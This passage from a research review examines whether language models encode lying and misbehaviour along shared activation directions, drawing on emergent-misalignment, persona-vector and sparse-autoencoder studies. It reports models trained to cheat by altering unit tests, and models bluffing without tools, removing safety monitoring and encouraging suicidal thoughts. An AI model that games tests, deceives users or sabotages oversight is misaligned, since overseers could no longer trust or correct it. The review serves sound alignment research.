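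If amplifying instead means adding the evil vector in the ordinary way, a possible explanation is that the model uses this direction to recognise and avoid harmful conduct, so a stronger signal makes it more careful. Measuring the average component along the vector before and after fine-tuning would help to decide between these explanations.

The result need not conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that projecting a misalignment vector out of a misaligned model restored alignment. Their model's activations may have been on the misaligned side of zero along that vector, so removing it would have moved them away from misalignment. Either way, the name of a trait vector is a poor guide to the effect of removing it.

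### The Assistant Axis

Another possible explanation is that "bad" in these models partly means "unlike the assistant". Developers train chat models to play a helpful AI assistant, and liars, tyrants and flatterers all differ from that character. The directions for these traits could overlap for this reason, even if the traits had no badness in common.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three larger models play 275 roles, from consultant and engineer to bard and ghost. They collected 1,200 responses for each role and averaged the activations from the responses that expressed the role. The Assistant Axis is the model's mean activation for its default responses minus the mean across all the roles it fully adopted.

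The axis is close to the direction along which the roles vary most, their first principal component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The default assistant is near one end of this component, 3% of the full range from the edge, but well inside the range on the other leading components. The order of the roles along the first component is very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

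The most typical roles at the far end are strange rather than evil. They include a bohemian, a hermit, a bard and a ghost, along with a trickster in two of the models. Steering a model away from the assistant makes it more willing to take on other identities, and stronger steering often gives it a mystical, theatrical voice. This recalls the theatrical feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in both the evil and hallucination vectors.

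Leaving the assistant role can still lead to harm. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B's activations moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis, and the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range reduced such responses.

Honesty probably lies partly along this axis. Lu and colleagues also made vectors for 240 traits. In Qwen 3 32B, "transparent" was among the traits associated with the assistant end, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" were at the other end.

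The account also explains Nghiem and colleagues' two groups of traits. One of their harmlessness prompts describes a safe and harmless assistant, and the corrigible model in the prompt against power-seeking is a similar character. In the earlier example, the evil and hallucination vectors had a cosine of 0.5 only because both started from the helpful assistant. By the same arithmetic, if every desirable direction runs towards the assistant and every undesirable one runs away from it, the cosines are 0.5 within each group and −0.5 between them. Gemma's averages are fairly close to this, at 0.381 and 0.367 within the groups and −0.454 between them. Qwen's undesirable traits have an average cosine of 0.007, which fits this pattern no better than it fits a general misbehaviour direction.

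Deceit may also vary separately from how much a role differs from the assistant. In Qwen 3 32B, the roles at one end of the third principal component include a spy, a saboteur and a smuggler, with caregivers and counsellors at the other end. This component is by construction at right angles to the first, which tracks likeness to the assistant. The evidence is slight, because a robot is at the same end as the spy and the third component differs between models.

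The assistant and misbehaviour accounts can both be partly true. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* distinguishes features for misaligned personas, which drive misalignment, from assistant-like features that protect against it. New prompts could help to show how far each account holds for honesty. One direction could contrast a truthful hermit with a deceitful one, both far from the assistant, and another could contrast a truthful consultant with a deceitful one, both close to it.

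### How people associate traits

The overlaps may have formed before assistant training. Lu and colleagues fed the role-playing texts to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has had no such training, and found nearly identical principal components. A base model learns from human writing, where some combinations of traits appear far more often than others.

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) compared a model's trait directions with the way people judge character. Their human data came from an online quiz in which about 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two traits count as close if characters who score highly on one tend to score highly on the other. To find the model's trait directions, they generated responses from Qwen 2.5 7B for both ends of 385 such scales and subtracted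 the mean activations at one end from those at the other.

The human and model similarities matched closely, with a correlation of 0.77 across all pairs of traits and 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs within groups of near-synonyms. Geng and colleagues conclude that the structure is latent in language and that a model can learn it from text alone.

Their method may exaggerate the match. They brought out each trait by telling the model to play the characters whom the volunteers had rated highest or lowest on it. They filled the 3,850 character slots for the 385 scales with only 877 characters, so many characters served for several traits. If the same villain represents both cruelty and dishonesty, the two vectors will share whatever the model associates with that villain. On 220 scales where they could compare the methods, the correlation was 0.775 with characters and 0.635 with trait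 words alone, which is still far above chance.

The model's trait vectors varied along more than one dimension, rather than along a single line from good to bad. The first principal component explained 37% of the variation and mostly concerned competence, with scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant and factual to exaggerating. The second explained 22% and concerned warmth, including the scales cruel to kind and forgiving to vengeful. Psychologists found the same two dimensions in human judgements decades ago.

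Sticking to the facts and being kind belong mainly to different components, which are at right angles. In this model, a careless attitude to facts, such as exaggeration, seems closer to ignorance than to cruelty, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction for all bad conduct. Exaggeration is not the same as lying, though, and a scale can have some weight on both components.

The vectors also tend to reflect how a character speaks rather than what the character is like. When Geng and colleagues applied them to lines of dialogue, Robin Hood's companion Little John scored as cold because he speaks bluntly, although people rate him as warm. The opposite error might occur with a liar who speaks warmly.

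Trait vectors can overlap even when the traits have no moral content. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the persona-vector method to make vectors for the two ends of each Big Five dimension. They describe the dimensions as approximately orthogonal, but found a positive cosine between nervous and careless. They suggest this is because texts about anxious people often mention lapses of attention. Lying and cruelty could be linked in the same way if they often appear together in text.

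### Overlap without a common cause

If a model has learned from text to represent liars and villains in similar ways, the shared part of those representations may still affect its behaviour, as the component hypothesis predicts. But the overlap may also reflect associations that don't affect whether the model lies. Geng and colleagues say that their comparison is structural and not causal, because matching geometry doesn't establish that the model uses it.

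Nor do positive cosines among several traits require one element common to all of them. Let x, y and z be three unrelated features of equal length, at right angles to one another, and suppose that

honesty = x + y, harmlessness = y + z, helpfulness = x + z

Suppose three traits have the directions x + y, y + z and x + z, where x, y and z are orthogonal features of equal length. Each pair of traits shares one feature and has a cosine of 0.5, which is higher than the average among desirable traits in any of the four models that Nghiem and colleagues tested. No feature belongs to all three traits, but their average points along x + y + z, which has a cosine of about 0.82 with each of them. A researcher who computed that average would seem to have found a general direction for good character, and steering along it would move the activations towards all three traits, even if the model had no single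 variable for goodness.

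## Whether emergently misaligned models share one direction

A lying direction can be part of a general misbehaviour direction only if a general direction exists. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, lets researchers look for one without writing prompts about character. They can induce it in several models with different training data, compute a direction from each model's own bad answers, and check whether the directions agree. The directions usually agree closely across models trained on different kinds of bad advice, but agreement is weak or absent for models trained on insecure code or profanity.

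### A direction from bad medical advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 18.8% of the time. For each of the model's 48 layers, they computed a vector equal to the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. When they added a vector from one of the middle layers to the original chat model, up to 50% of its answers became misaligned.

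The ablation tests used a smaller fine-tune with nine adapters, which are small trainable additions to weight matrices whose original weights stay fixed. This model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time. Ablating each layer's own vector reduced the rate to 0%, and ablating the layer-24 vector from every layer reduced it to 1%. Ablating the same layer-24 vector, which came from training on medical advice, also reduced misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model with 336 larger adapters trained on reckless sports advice.

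Soligo and colleagues also made vectors from answers about particular topics. Steering with the gender vector made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. The topic vectors had cosine similarities of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment vector, so each may be a mixture of general misalignment and a topic. A lying vector made in the same way from a misaligned model's deceptive and aligned answers could overlap with the general vector for the same reason. To isolate lying, researchers would need to compare deceptive answers with answers that are equally harmful but sincere.

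### Unrelated vectors with similar effects

A single minimal adapter can also cause emergent misalignment. It steers the model by adding a fixed vector, B, at each token, multiplied by a number it computes from that token's activation. Soligo and colleagues expected B to resemble their misalignment direction, but the cosine between the two was only 0.04, so the misalignment direction accounts for only 0.16% of B's squared length.

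They found evidence for two explanations. One is that both vectors contain the same relevant direction, hidden by noise. Projecting the main direction out of B barely changed B but reduced misalignment by 30%, so the tiny shared part has a large effect. Most of the misalignment remained, however, so the shared part can't be the whole explanation.

The other explanation is that different vectors have similar effects in later layers. Suppose x, y and z are perpendicular unit vectors, and a later layer adds z whenever it receives x or y. Adding x changes the later activations by x + z, because the residual stream keeps the original x, and adding y changes them by y + z. These changes have a cosine similarity of 0.5, even though x and y have a cosine similarity of 0. When Soligo and colleagues steered with B and the main direction separately, the changes in later layers had a cosine similarity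 of 0.42, well above the value for random vectors.

In a more extreme case, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* compares four harmful-code vectors with a vector optimised to make the model answer "Killing all humans" to a question about having fun. The cosines between that vector and the harmful-code vectors were only 0.08 to 0.11. Steering with one of the code vectors at low strength produced general misalignment, such as plans to suppress dissent. At high strength, the answers turned to code and hacking. The author speculates that weak steering conveys only the information that fits the question, namely that the answer should be bad.

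A small cosine similarity between a dishonesty direction and a misalignment direction would not prove that they have separate effects. Researchers would also need to compare the changes each causes in later layers.

### Agreement on advice and disagreement on code

Three further comparisons show where the agreement holds. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, computed misalignment directions in two 32-billion-parameter models. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six datasets and subtracted the model's mean activation for harmless answers from its mean activation for harmful ones. In a draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Hunter compared six vectors from versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

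| Study | Base model | Training data compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues | Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular artistic tastes | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
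| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Medical, financial and sports advice | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Legal and security advice | 0.81 |
| Weckauff and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice with legal or security advice | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Hunter | Llama 3.1 8B | Financial and sports advice | 0.746 |
| Hunter | Llama 3.1 8B | Medical advice and profanity | −0.235 |

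The advice models' misalignment also involves some of the same attention heads. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model towards the misalignment direction, and three heads appeared in the top five for every fine-tune. Replacing the outputs of a fine-tuned model's top five heads with those of the original model cut misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance, and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random sets of heads had less effect in every case. The test used only nine prompts, and every example used to compute the directions came from the medical model, which could make the three fine-tunes look more alike than they are.

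The low cosines for code suggest that some of this agreement comes from the format of the training data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training data caused 52.5% less misalignment on average when the same content was written as code rather than as advice. They also found that fine-tuning had the greatest effect on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from the training data and harmfulness. Medical and financial advice may give similar directions partly because both involve someone asking what to do.

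Ablating a direction from a model trained on a different data format could even increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice was misaligned 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. This is strong evidence that no single ablation reduces misalignment in every model. The code direction could still be relevant to misalignment, because ablating it may have removed a protective component. The same may have happened with the evil vector that suppressed misalignment.

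A different method did find common structure in code and advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran the original Qwen2.5-14B on the same response twice, once after a description of a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. The response was identical, so the difference in activations had to come from the description. Nadaf used these differences to find four directions in each of four subjects, including sports and code. The four sets overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random sets. A model can therefore represent a reckless speaker similarly in code and in advice, even if fine-tuning on the two produces quite different misalignment vectors.

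Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random ones had no effect. But removing the original directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the broad misalignment may have disappeared because the fine-tuning no longer worked. All of Nadaf's results come from one model.

### Profanity and harmful advice

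Hunter makes the clearest claim that there are several unrelated directions. The profanity model was trained on answers that were helpful but full of swearing, and a companion model was trained on openly malicious answers. The vectors from these two models pointed about 100° away from the vectors for medical advice. The two groups of vectors shared only 5.6% of their variance, the square of a projection of 0.236.

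When used for steering, Hunter's profanity and malice vectors were 57–64% effective on the advice models, while the advice vectors were only 12–15% effective on Hunter's models. The overlap between two vectors is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference. Hunter suggests that the profanity and malice vectors have broader effects. But the steered models also differed, and a judge may give abusive language a bad score even when the advice is sound.

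The exact figures are weak evidence. The draft's introduction describes a dominant shared component, but its conclusion rejects a shared core. Most conditions had only one training run. Hunter trained the profanity and malicious models, while other researchers trained the advice models, so differences between the two groups could come from the training procedure as well as the type of misbehaviour. The vectors also came from slightly different layers, which can lower the cosine similarity even between models that represent misalignment in the same way.

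The comparison between two medical models trained independently by different teams is more convincing, because their vectors had a cosine of 0.853. Random variation between training runs is therefore less likely to explain the gap between medical advice and profanity. Hunter's results suggest that it is worth testing rude and malicious models alongside advice models, which most studies of convergence have not done.

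### Harmful conduct and self-description

Weckauff and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's behaviour and its description of itself often don't change together, as they should if one direction controlled the model's whole character. They showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. Models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned one. Yet over ten attempts at each question, the legal model gave at least one harmful answer to 92% of questions, the security model to 97% and the insecure-code model to 65%.

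The researchers then computed a self-assessment direction from answers in which a model rated itself as misaligned or aligned. In all six models, its cosine similarity with the harmful-behaviour direction was close to zero. The models also grouped differently by harmful-behaviour direction than by self-description, since the medical model's direction was close to those of the legal and security models.

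A model that behaves harmfully and calls itself aligned is lying only if it represents itself as misaligned. The self-assessment direction can't show whether it does, because it separates favourable self-ratings from unfavourable ones, whether or not they are true. The two tasks also differ in form, which could lower the cosine. All six models answered the same 350 questions, so if certain topics drew harmful answers from every model, those topics would become part of every harmful-behaviour direction and could raise the cosines between models.

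### What the shared direction might represent

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes a lasting disposition, which they call character. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on an "evil" assistant's answers to ordinary questions about subjects such as health, and trained other versions on incorrect advice. The evil data caused strong misalignment but left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged, while the incorrect advice lowered those scores and caused almost no misalignment. Training examples that moved the activations further along the evil persona vector led to more evil answers.

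This is good evidence that malice in the training data matters more than factual error. It is weaker evidence for a hidden variable, because the evil answers displayed the trait openly, so the model could have learned to imitate them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their persona-vector evidence is correlational.

Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. In models they fine-tuned on insecure code, answers became less harmful as questions moved further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When they told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. But individual models varied widely. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this test does not distinguish prompting from fine-tuning in that model.

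If emergent misalignment involves a change of character, fine-tuning could corrupt every role the model plays, so that it gives cruel advice even when playing a kind nurse. A shared direction would then represent badness that can attach to any character. Fine-tuning could instead miscast the model, leaving the roles unchanged but making it play a villain where it used to play the assistant. The shared direction would then represent which character is speaking.

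An emergently misaligned model may lie because it has taken on a character that lies, even if the direction that selects the character contains nothing specific to dishonesty. Nadaf's directions fit this reading because they come from telling the model who is speaking. However, they contrast reckless speakers with careful ones, and a reckless person can be sincere. Asking misaligned models to play honest and dishonest versions of the same role would help test this reading, although the instruction to play a role may change how they behave.

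### Whether these studies measured lying

None of these comparisons measured lying separately by checking a model's statements against its beliefs. Soligo and colleagues scored alignment as a whole. Li and colleagues used a judge that gave each answer a single score for how "harmful, deceptive, evil, or misaligned" it was. Weckauff and colleagues used an honest–dishonest scale only for models' ratings of themselves. Su and colleagues' hallucination trait covers confident fabrication without testing whether the model knows the truth, and their misalignment score excludes answers that are merely incorrect. Hunter names deception as a type of misalignment still to be tested.

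*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately across eight models and 13 training datasets. Models with similar overall misalignment rates often had very different rates of the individual behaviours, so two equally misaligned models could differ in how often they lie.

Many of the questions ask for wishes, opinions or ways to make money, and a model can answer them cruelly without asserting anything it represents as false. Bad medical advice does contain false claims, but they are lies only if the fine-tuned model still represents the correct answer. Researchers could check this by asking the model about the same medical facts in a neutral setting. They could then compute one direction from claims that contradict the model's beliefs and another from harmful advice that it appears to believe.

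## Separate toxic-persona and deception features in GPT-4o

A vector computed from a misaligned model's bad answers combines everything those answers have in common, so it can't show whether the model represents lying separately from cruelty or crime. Researchers at OpenAI split GPT-4o's activations into millions of narrower features. A feature for toxic characters controls emergent misalignment more strongly than any other they tested, and another feature responds to characters who deceive each other. Adding the deception feature, but not the toxic one, makes GPT-4o more likely to bluff when it lacks the tool a question requires. This suggests that lying is at least partly separate from the toxic persona in this model, although the researchers call the experiment preliminary.

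### How OpenAI found the features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features. It approximates an activation h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature and each a is that feature's current activity. The network had 2.1 million features to choose from but could use only 64 for each token. It learned them from 136 billion tokens of text, using the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. Wang and colleagues chose the base model because they expected the representations that matter most for generalisation to form during pretraining.

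Sparse autoencoders are trained without concept labels. This avoids the mixed contrasts in persona-vector prompts, but it doesn't remove the associations in ordinary text, where characters who lie may often be villains too.

To find the features behind emergent misalignment, the researchers fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o, one on insecure code and eight on obviously wrong answers, each in a different subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 prompts that might elicit misalignment, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly, and ranked the features by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. Each feature's number is its rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest increase.

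A feature can become more active without affecting behaviour, so Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. They took the 40 that caused the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, choosing the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten features with the strongest effects. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction with these features reduced misalignment.

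### The ten features that control misalignment best

| Feature | Number | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | Satire that recommends unethical or reckless schemes |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | Sarcastic reported speech |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic question-and-answer exchanges |
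| What not to do | 340 | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Fan fiction from many franchises |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | Text from mixed genres |
| Understatement | 249 | Stories that play down how much something matters |
| Scathing review | 269 | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| First-person narrative | 573 | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

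The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, and steering with it made answers read like a comically evil character's. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reproduces some of the passages that activate the feature most. In one, a German fighter pilot laughs about firing on a crowd. In another, a character in Harry Potter fan fiction plots to trap Harry into marriage. The plotter intends to mislead someone, but the pilot seems to be boasting about things he really did, so the feature can respond to cruelty that involves no lie.

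In the chat version of GPT-4o, the same feature responds to jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. It is most active on jailbreaks that instruct the model to become an unrestricted character. Wang and colleagues tested 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and found that the feature's peak activity distinguished persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. They conclude that the feature represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. That character may well be deceitful, because one of the chat prompts that activate the feature most strongly is a request for a careers adviser whose advice may involve deception, manipulation or crime.

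Six of the other features involve sarcasm, some only loosely. Sarcasm resembles lying because the speaker says something they don't believe, but a sarcastic speaker expects the listener to notice. The words most closely aligned with the "sarcasm and satire" feature include "fake" and "pretend". A dishonesty direction computed only from true and false statements could therefore pick up sarcasm as well as lying, especially if some of the false statements are absurd.

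None of the ten features is specifically about lying, but the search could easily have missed a feature that made GPT-4o lie more without making it sound malicious. The grader counted answers as misaligned if they showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. This included fantasising about deceiving people, but not giving a calm, false answer to a factual question.

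Wang and colleagues also calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of the ten directions. The directions were significantly more similar to each other than random features are, but far from identical. The most similar were the "what not to do" feature and the three features with "sarcasm" or "sarcastic" in their names. Some overlap is unsurprising because the researchers chose all ten for the same effect on behaviour. As with the trait directions, the overlap need not come from a single component that all of them share.

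### Illegal advice without factual errors

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with these features and tested it on 179 prompts covering a wider range of behaviour. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while the "sarcasm and satire" feature did increase them. If one direction controlled all bad conduct, steering with any of these features should have increased every kind of misconduct.

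This is good evidence that giving false information and giving criminal advice can change separately. It is weaker evidence about lying, because a factual error may be an honest mistake. A deceitful character might also answer ordinary factual questions correctly and lie only when it had something to gain.

In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how well the original GPT-4o predicted the text of each fine-tuning dataset, with and without steering. Adding the toxic persona feature improved its predictions on every dataset of incorrect advice and worsened them on almost every dataset of correct advice. The feature was therefore already linked to bad advice before fine-tuning, which helps to explain why fine-tuning strengthens it. This result is compatible with the lack of extra factual errors, because steering can make a wrong answer more likely while the correct one remains the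 most likely.

The effects of training on bad advice also depend on how obvious the errors are. In one training example, a user asks about nosebleeds after using a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the "sarcasm and satire" and "sarcasm in fiction" features, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate the "understatement" feature. Models trained on the subtly wrong answers were slightly more misaligned overall than those trained on the obviously wrong ones, but they were less likely to recommend illegal acts or give absurd replies.

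Subtly wrong advice is closer to a lie because a reader might believe it. Understatement could also mislead someone about a danger, and the words aligned with the understatement feature include "harmless" and "ordinary". This feature may have more to do with dishonesty than the toxic-persona feature does, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misconduct in any fine-tuned model.

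### Similar features in open models

Similar features also appear in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a version trained on good advice on the same subject. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active in the misaligned versions.

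They chose 126 of these and related features by hand and steered the well-behaved models with them. Steering with 25 of the features caused misalignment while keeping the answers coherent. The strongest was a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, which resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona. It made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned. Three of the four effective features in Llama matched ones reported in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025).

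The features again had different effects. When Vetter and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with each feature on the same prompt, one produced fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, another rigid moral rules for men and women, and a third calls for mass mobilisation. In Qwen, steering with the strongest feature, a "Machiavellian strategist", made 16% of answers misaligned. Such a strategist is presumably willing to deceive, but the judge scored alignment as a whole, so the result doesn't show whether steering made Qwen lie.

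As a control, Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the features whose activity had risen most. The highest coherent misalignment rate for these features averaged 0.2% or less in every model, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked features. Steering with an arbitrary feature therefore rarely makes a model malicious, which makes the results for the hand-picked features more convincing.

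### Models trained to cheat

The most direct comparison of toxicity and deception is in an appendix on reward hacking in Wang and colleagues' paper. Reward hacking is when a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. The researchers studied reward hacking in two models.

The first model was GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheat on unit tests, the small checks programmers use to confirm that code works. The answers altered the tests, skipped them or wrote the expected results directly into the code. A control version was trained on answers that contained no attempt to cheat. The second model, from the o3-mini family, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader failed to catch changes to the tests. By the end of training it cheated about 80% of the time, while a control trained with a stricter grader almost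 never tried to cheat.

All of these models scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Wang and colleagues suspected subtler problems, so they ran three more tests:

- **Tool deception:** the model receives a question that requires a tool it can't use, and the test measures whether it confidently states an answer anyway.
- **Oversight sabotage:** the model has a goal that conflicts with safety monitoring, such as making software run faster, and an opportunity to remove the monitoring.
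- **Invented facts:** the model receives questions about events after its training data ends.

Training GPT-4o to cheat raised its scores on tool deception, oversight sabotage and invented facts. The cheating o3-mini model scored higher than its control only on the first two. That gap developed during training, as the cheating model's scores rose and the control's fell.

These results show that a model can become more willing to mislead people or remove oversight while giving no answers that the main test counts as malicious. However, toxic persona activity on the misalignment prompts was higher in the cheating version of GPT-4o than in its control. It was lower than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that the toxic persona feature could give early warning of bad behaviour that a standard test misses.

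The increase might also be a side effect of overlap between the toxic persona feature and a feature for cheating. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this kind of explanation in open models. Features of data that causes emergent misalignment were closer to features of harmful behaviour than features of other data were. Filtering out the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. The study was about emergent misalignment, so its results only suggest what may have happened in the cheating models.

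### A separate deception feature

Wang and colleagues then looked for features behind the cheating model's new behaviour. They steered with the top 100 features that were active on the prompts from the three tests after fine-tuning. One feature was most active on conversations in which one character lies to or deceives another, and it had the second-largest effect on tool deception of any feature they tried. Another responded to descriptions of crimes and had the largest effect on oversight sabotage.

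The researchers added these two features and the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o.

| Feature added | Tool deception | Oversight sabotage | Invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Descriptions of crimes | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Toxic persona | Did not rise | Rose | Rose |

The toxic persona feature is the best candidate for a general misbehaviour direction in GPT-4o, since it controls emergent misalignment better than any other feature tested. But adding it didn't make the model bluff about questions it lacked the tools to answer, which is hard to explain if all dishonesty depends on such a direction. So the extra toxic persona activity in the cheating model probably didn't cause that model's higher tool deception score.

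The rest of the table suggests some overlap. The deception feature increased oversight sabotage, which need not involve a lie, and the crime feature increased tool deception. Descriptions of crimes often include fraud, so the crime feature may partly represent deceit. GPT-4o may also link deception more closely with lawbreaking than with toxic speech. In that case, the component hypothesis would be partly right, but the toxic persona feature would not capture the shared part well.

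Wang and colleagues chose the deception feature because it scored well on tool deception, whereas they had picked the toxic persona feature for its effect on open malice. The features could therefore look specialised partly because the tests used to select them differed. This makes the deception feature's success on tool deception less surprising, but it doesn't explain why the toxic persona feature failed there.

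The appendix also doesn't report whether the deception feature makes GPT-4o recommend crimes or express cruelty on the main misalignment test. It only reports how the toxic persona feature affects deceptive behaviour. If the deception feature does have this effect, lying may lead to wider misconduct even though a toxic character doesn't necessarily bluff, but if it doesn't, the case for separate representations becomes much stronger.

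The tests also don't establish that the model lied. When a model answers without the necessary tool or invents facts, it may represent the answer as false, or it may produce something plausible without representing it as true or false. The toxic persona feature's effect on the invented-facts test could come from reducing the assistant's usual caution about what it doesn't know, which would also fit the finding that the feature didn't increase ordinary factual errors. OpenAI calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument" because some steered answers are incoherent or end abruptly.

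Two features with separate labels can still have directions that partly overlap. The autoencoder can use only 64 features per token, so its training favours combining things that often occur together into one feature. If most deceivers in its training text are wicked, the deception feature's direction could partly represent wickedness even if its label doesn't mention it. The cosine similarity between the deception and toxic persona features would help show whether this happened, but Wang and colleagues report cosines only among the ten misalignment features, which don't include the deception feature.

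### Losing the helpful assistant

The features described so far become more active when a model becomes misaligned. In a December 2025 follow-up, OpenAI examined the 1,000 features whose activity fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. Many of those with the strongest effects concerned explanations, practical advice and answers in question-and-answer text, which is roughly what a chat assistant produces. Adding them back to misaligned models restored alignment.

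The feature whose activation fell most was also the most effective at restoring alignment. Adding it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model and kept incoherent answers below 1%, while the other restoring features all increased incoherence. In chat conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies, so OpenAI named it the "assistant persona" feature. Steering towards it made answers clear, neutral and practical, while steering away from it made them abstract and whimsical.

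Many of these features could restore alignment in a misaligned model, but subtracting them from the original model did little to misalign it. The toxic persona and sarcasm features could both misalign the original model and realign a misaligned one. OpenAI uses this difference to distinguish features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it. Fine-tuning may therefore make a model malicious by strengthening the first kind and weakening the second, and a vector computed by subtracting the model's activations on good answers from those on bad answers would combine both changes.

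A weaker assistant persona could also make a model less honest without making it more deceptive. A helpful assistant normally admits when it lacks a tool or information about a recent event, and a model that no longer does this will do worse on both tests even if it has no tendency to mislead. Vetter and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 that fits this idea because it responds to polite expressions of uncertainty. Its activity fell in misaligned models, and restoring it reduced the medical model's misalignment from 27.5% to 1.25%. Neither they nor OpenAI tested whether restoring such features reduces lying.

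## Lying in emergently misaligned models, and how far honesty steering repairs it

Training a model on wrong maths or bad medical advice often makes it lie more about unrelated subjects, and training it to give false answers to trivia questions can make it more offensive. Dishonesty and malice could increase together because they share a general misbehaviour direction, or because fine-tuning strengthens two separate directions at once. A 2026 steering experiment is more informative because it changed honesty and also measured other misconduct. An honesty vector made an emergently misaligned model more honest than the original model, but more than a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

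### How MASK scores honesty

Ren and colleagues collected 1,500 scenarios of six kinds for MASK, which compares what a model states under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. Some scenarios concern well-known facts or facts supplied in the prompt. Others ask the model to defend an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation.

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of scenarios in which the model lies. Evasive answers do not count as lies, and neither do answers on subjects where the model has no consistent belief. A model can therefore raise its score by becoming vaguer or more confused, without telling the truth more often. The score also ignores omissions, such as leaving out a damaging fact.

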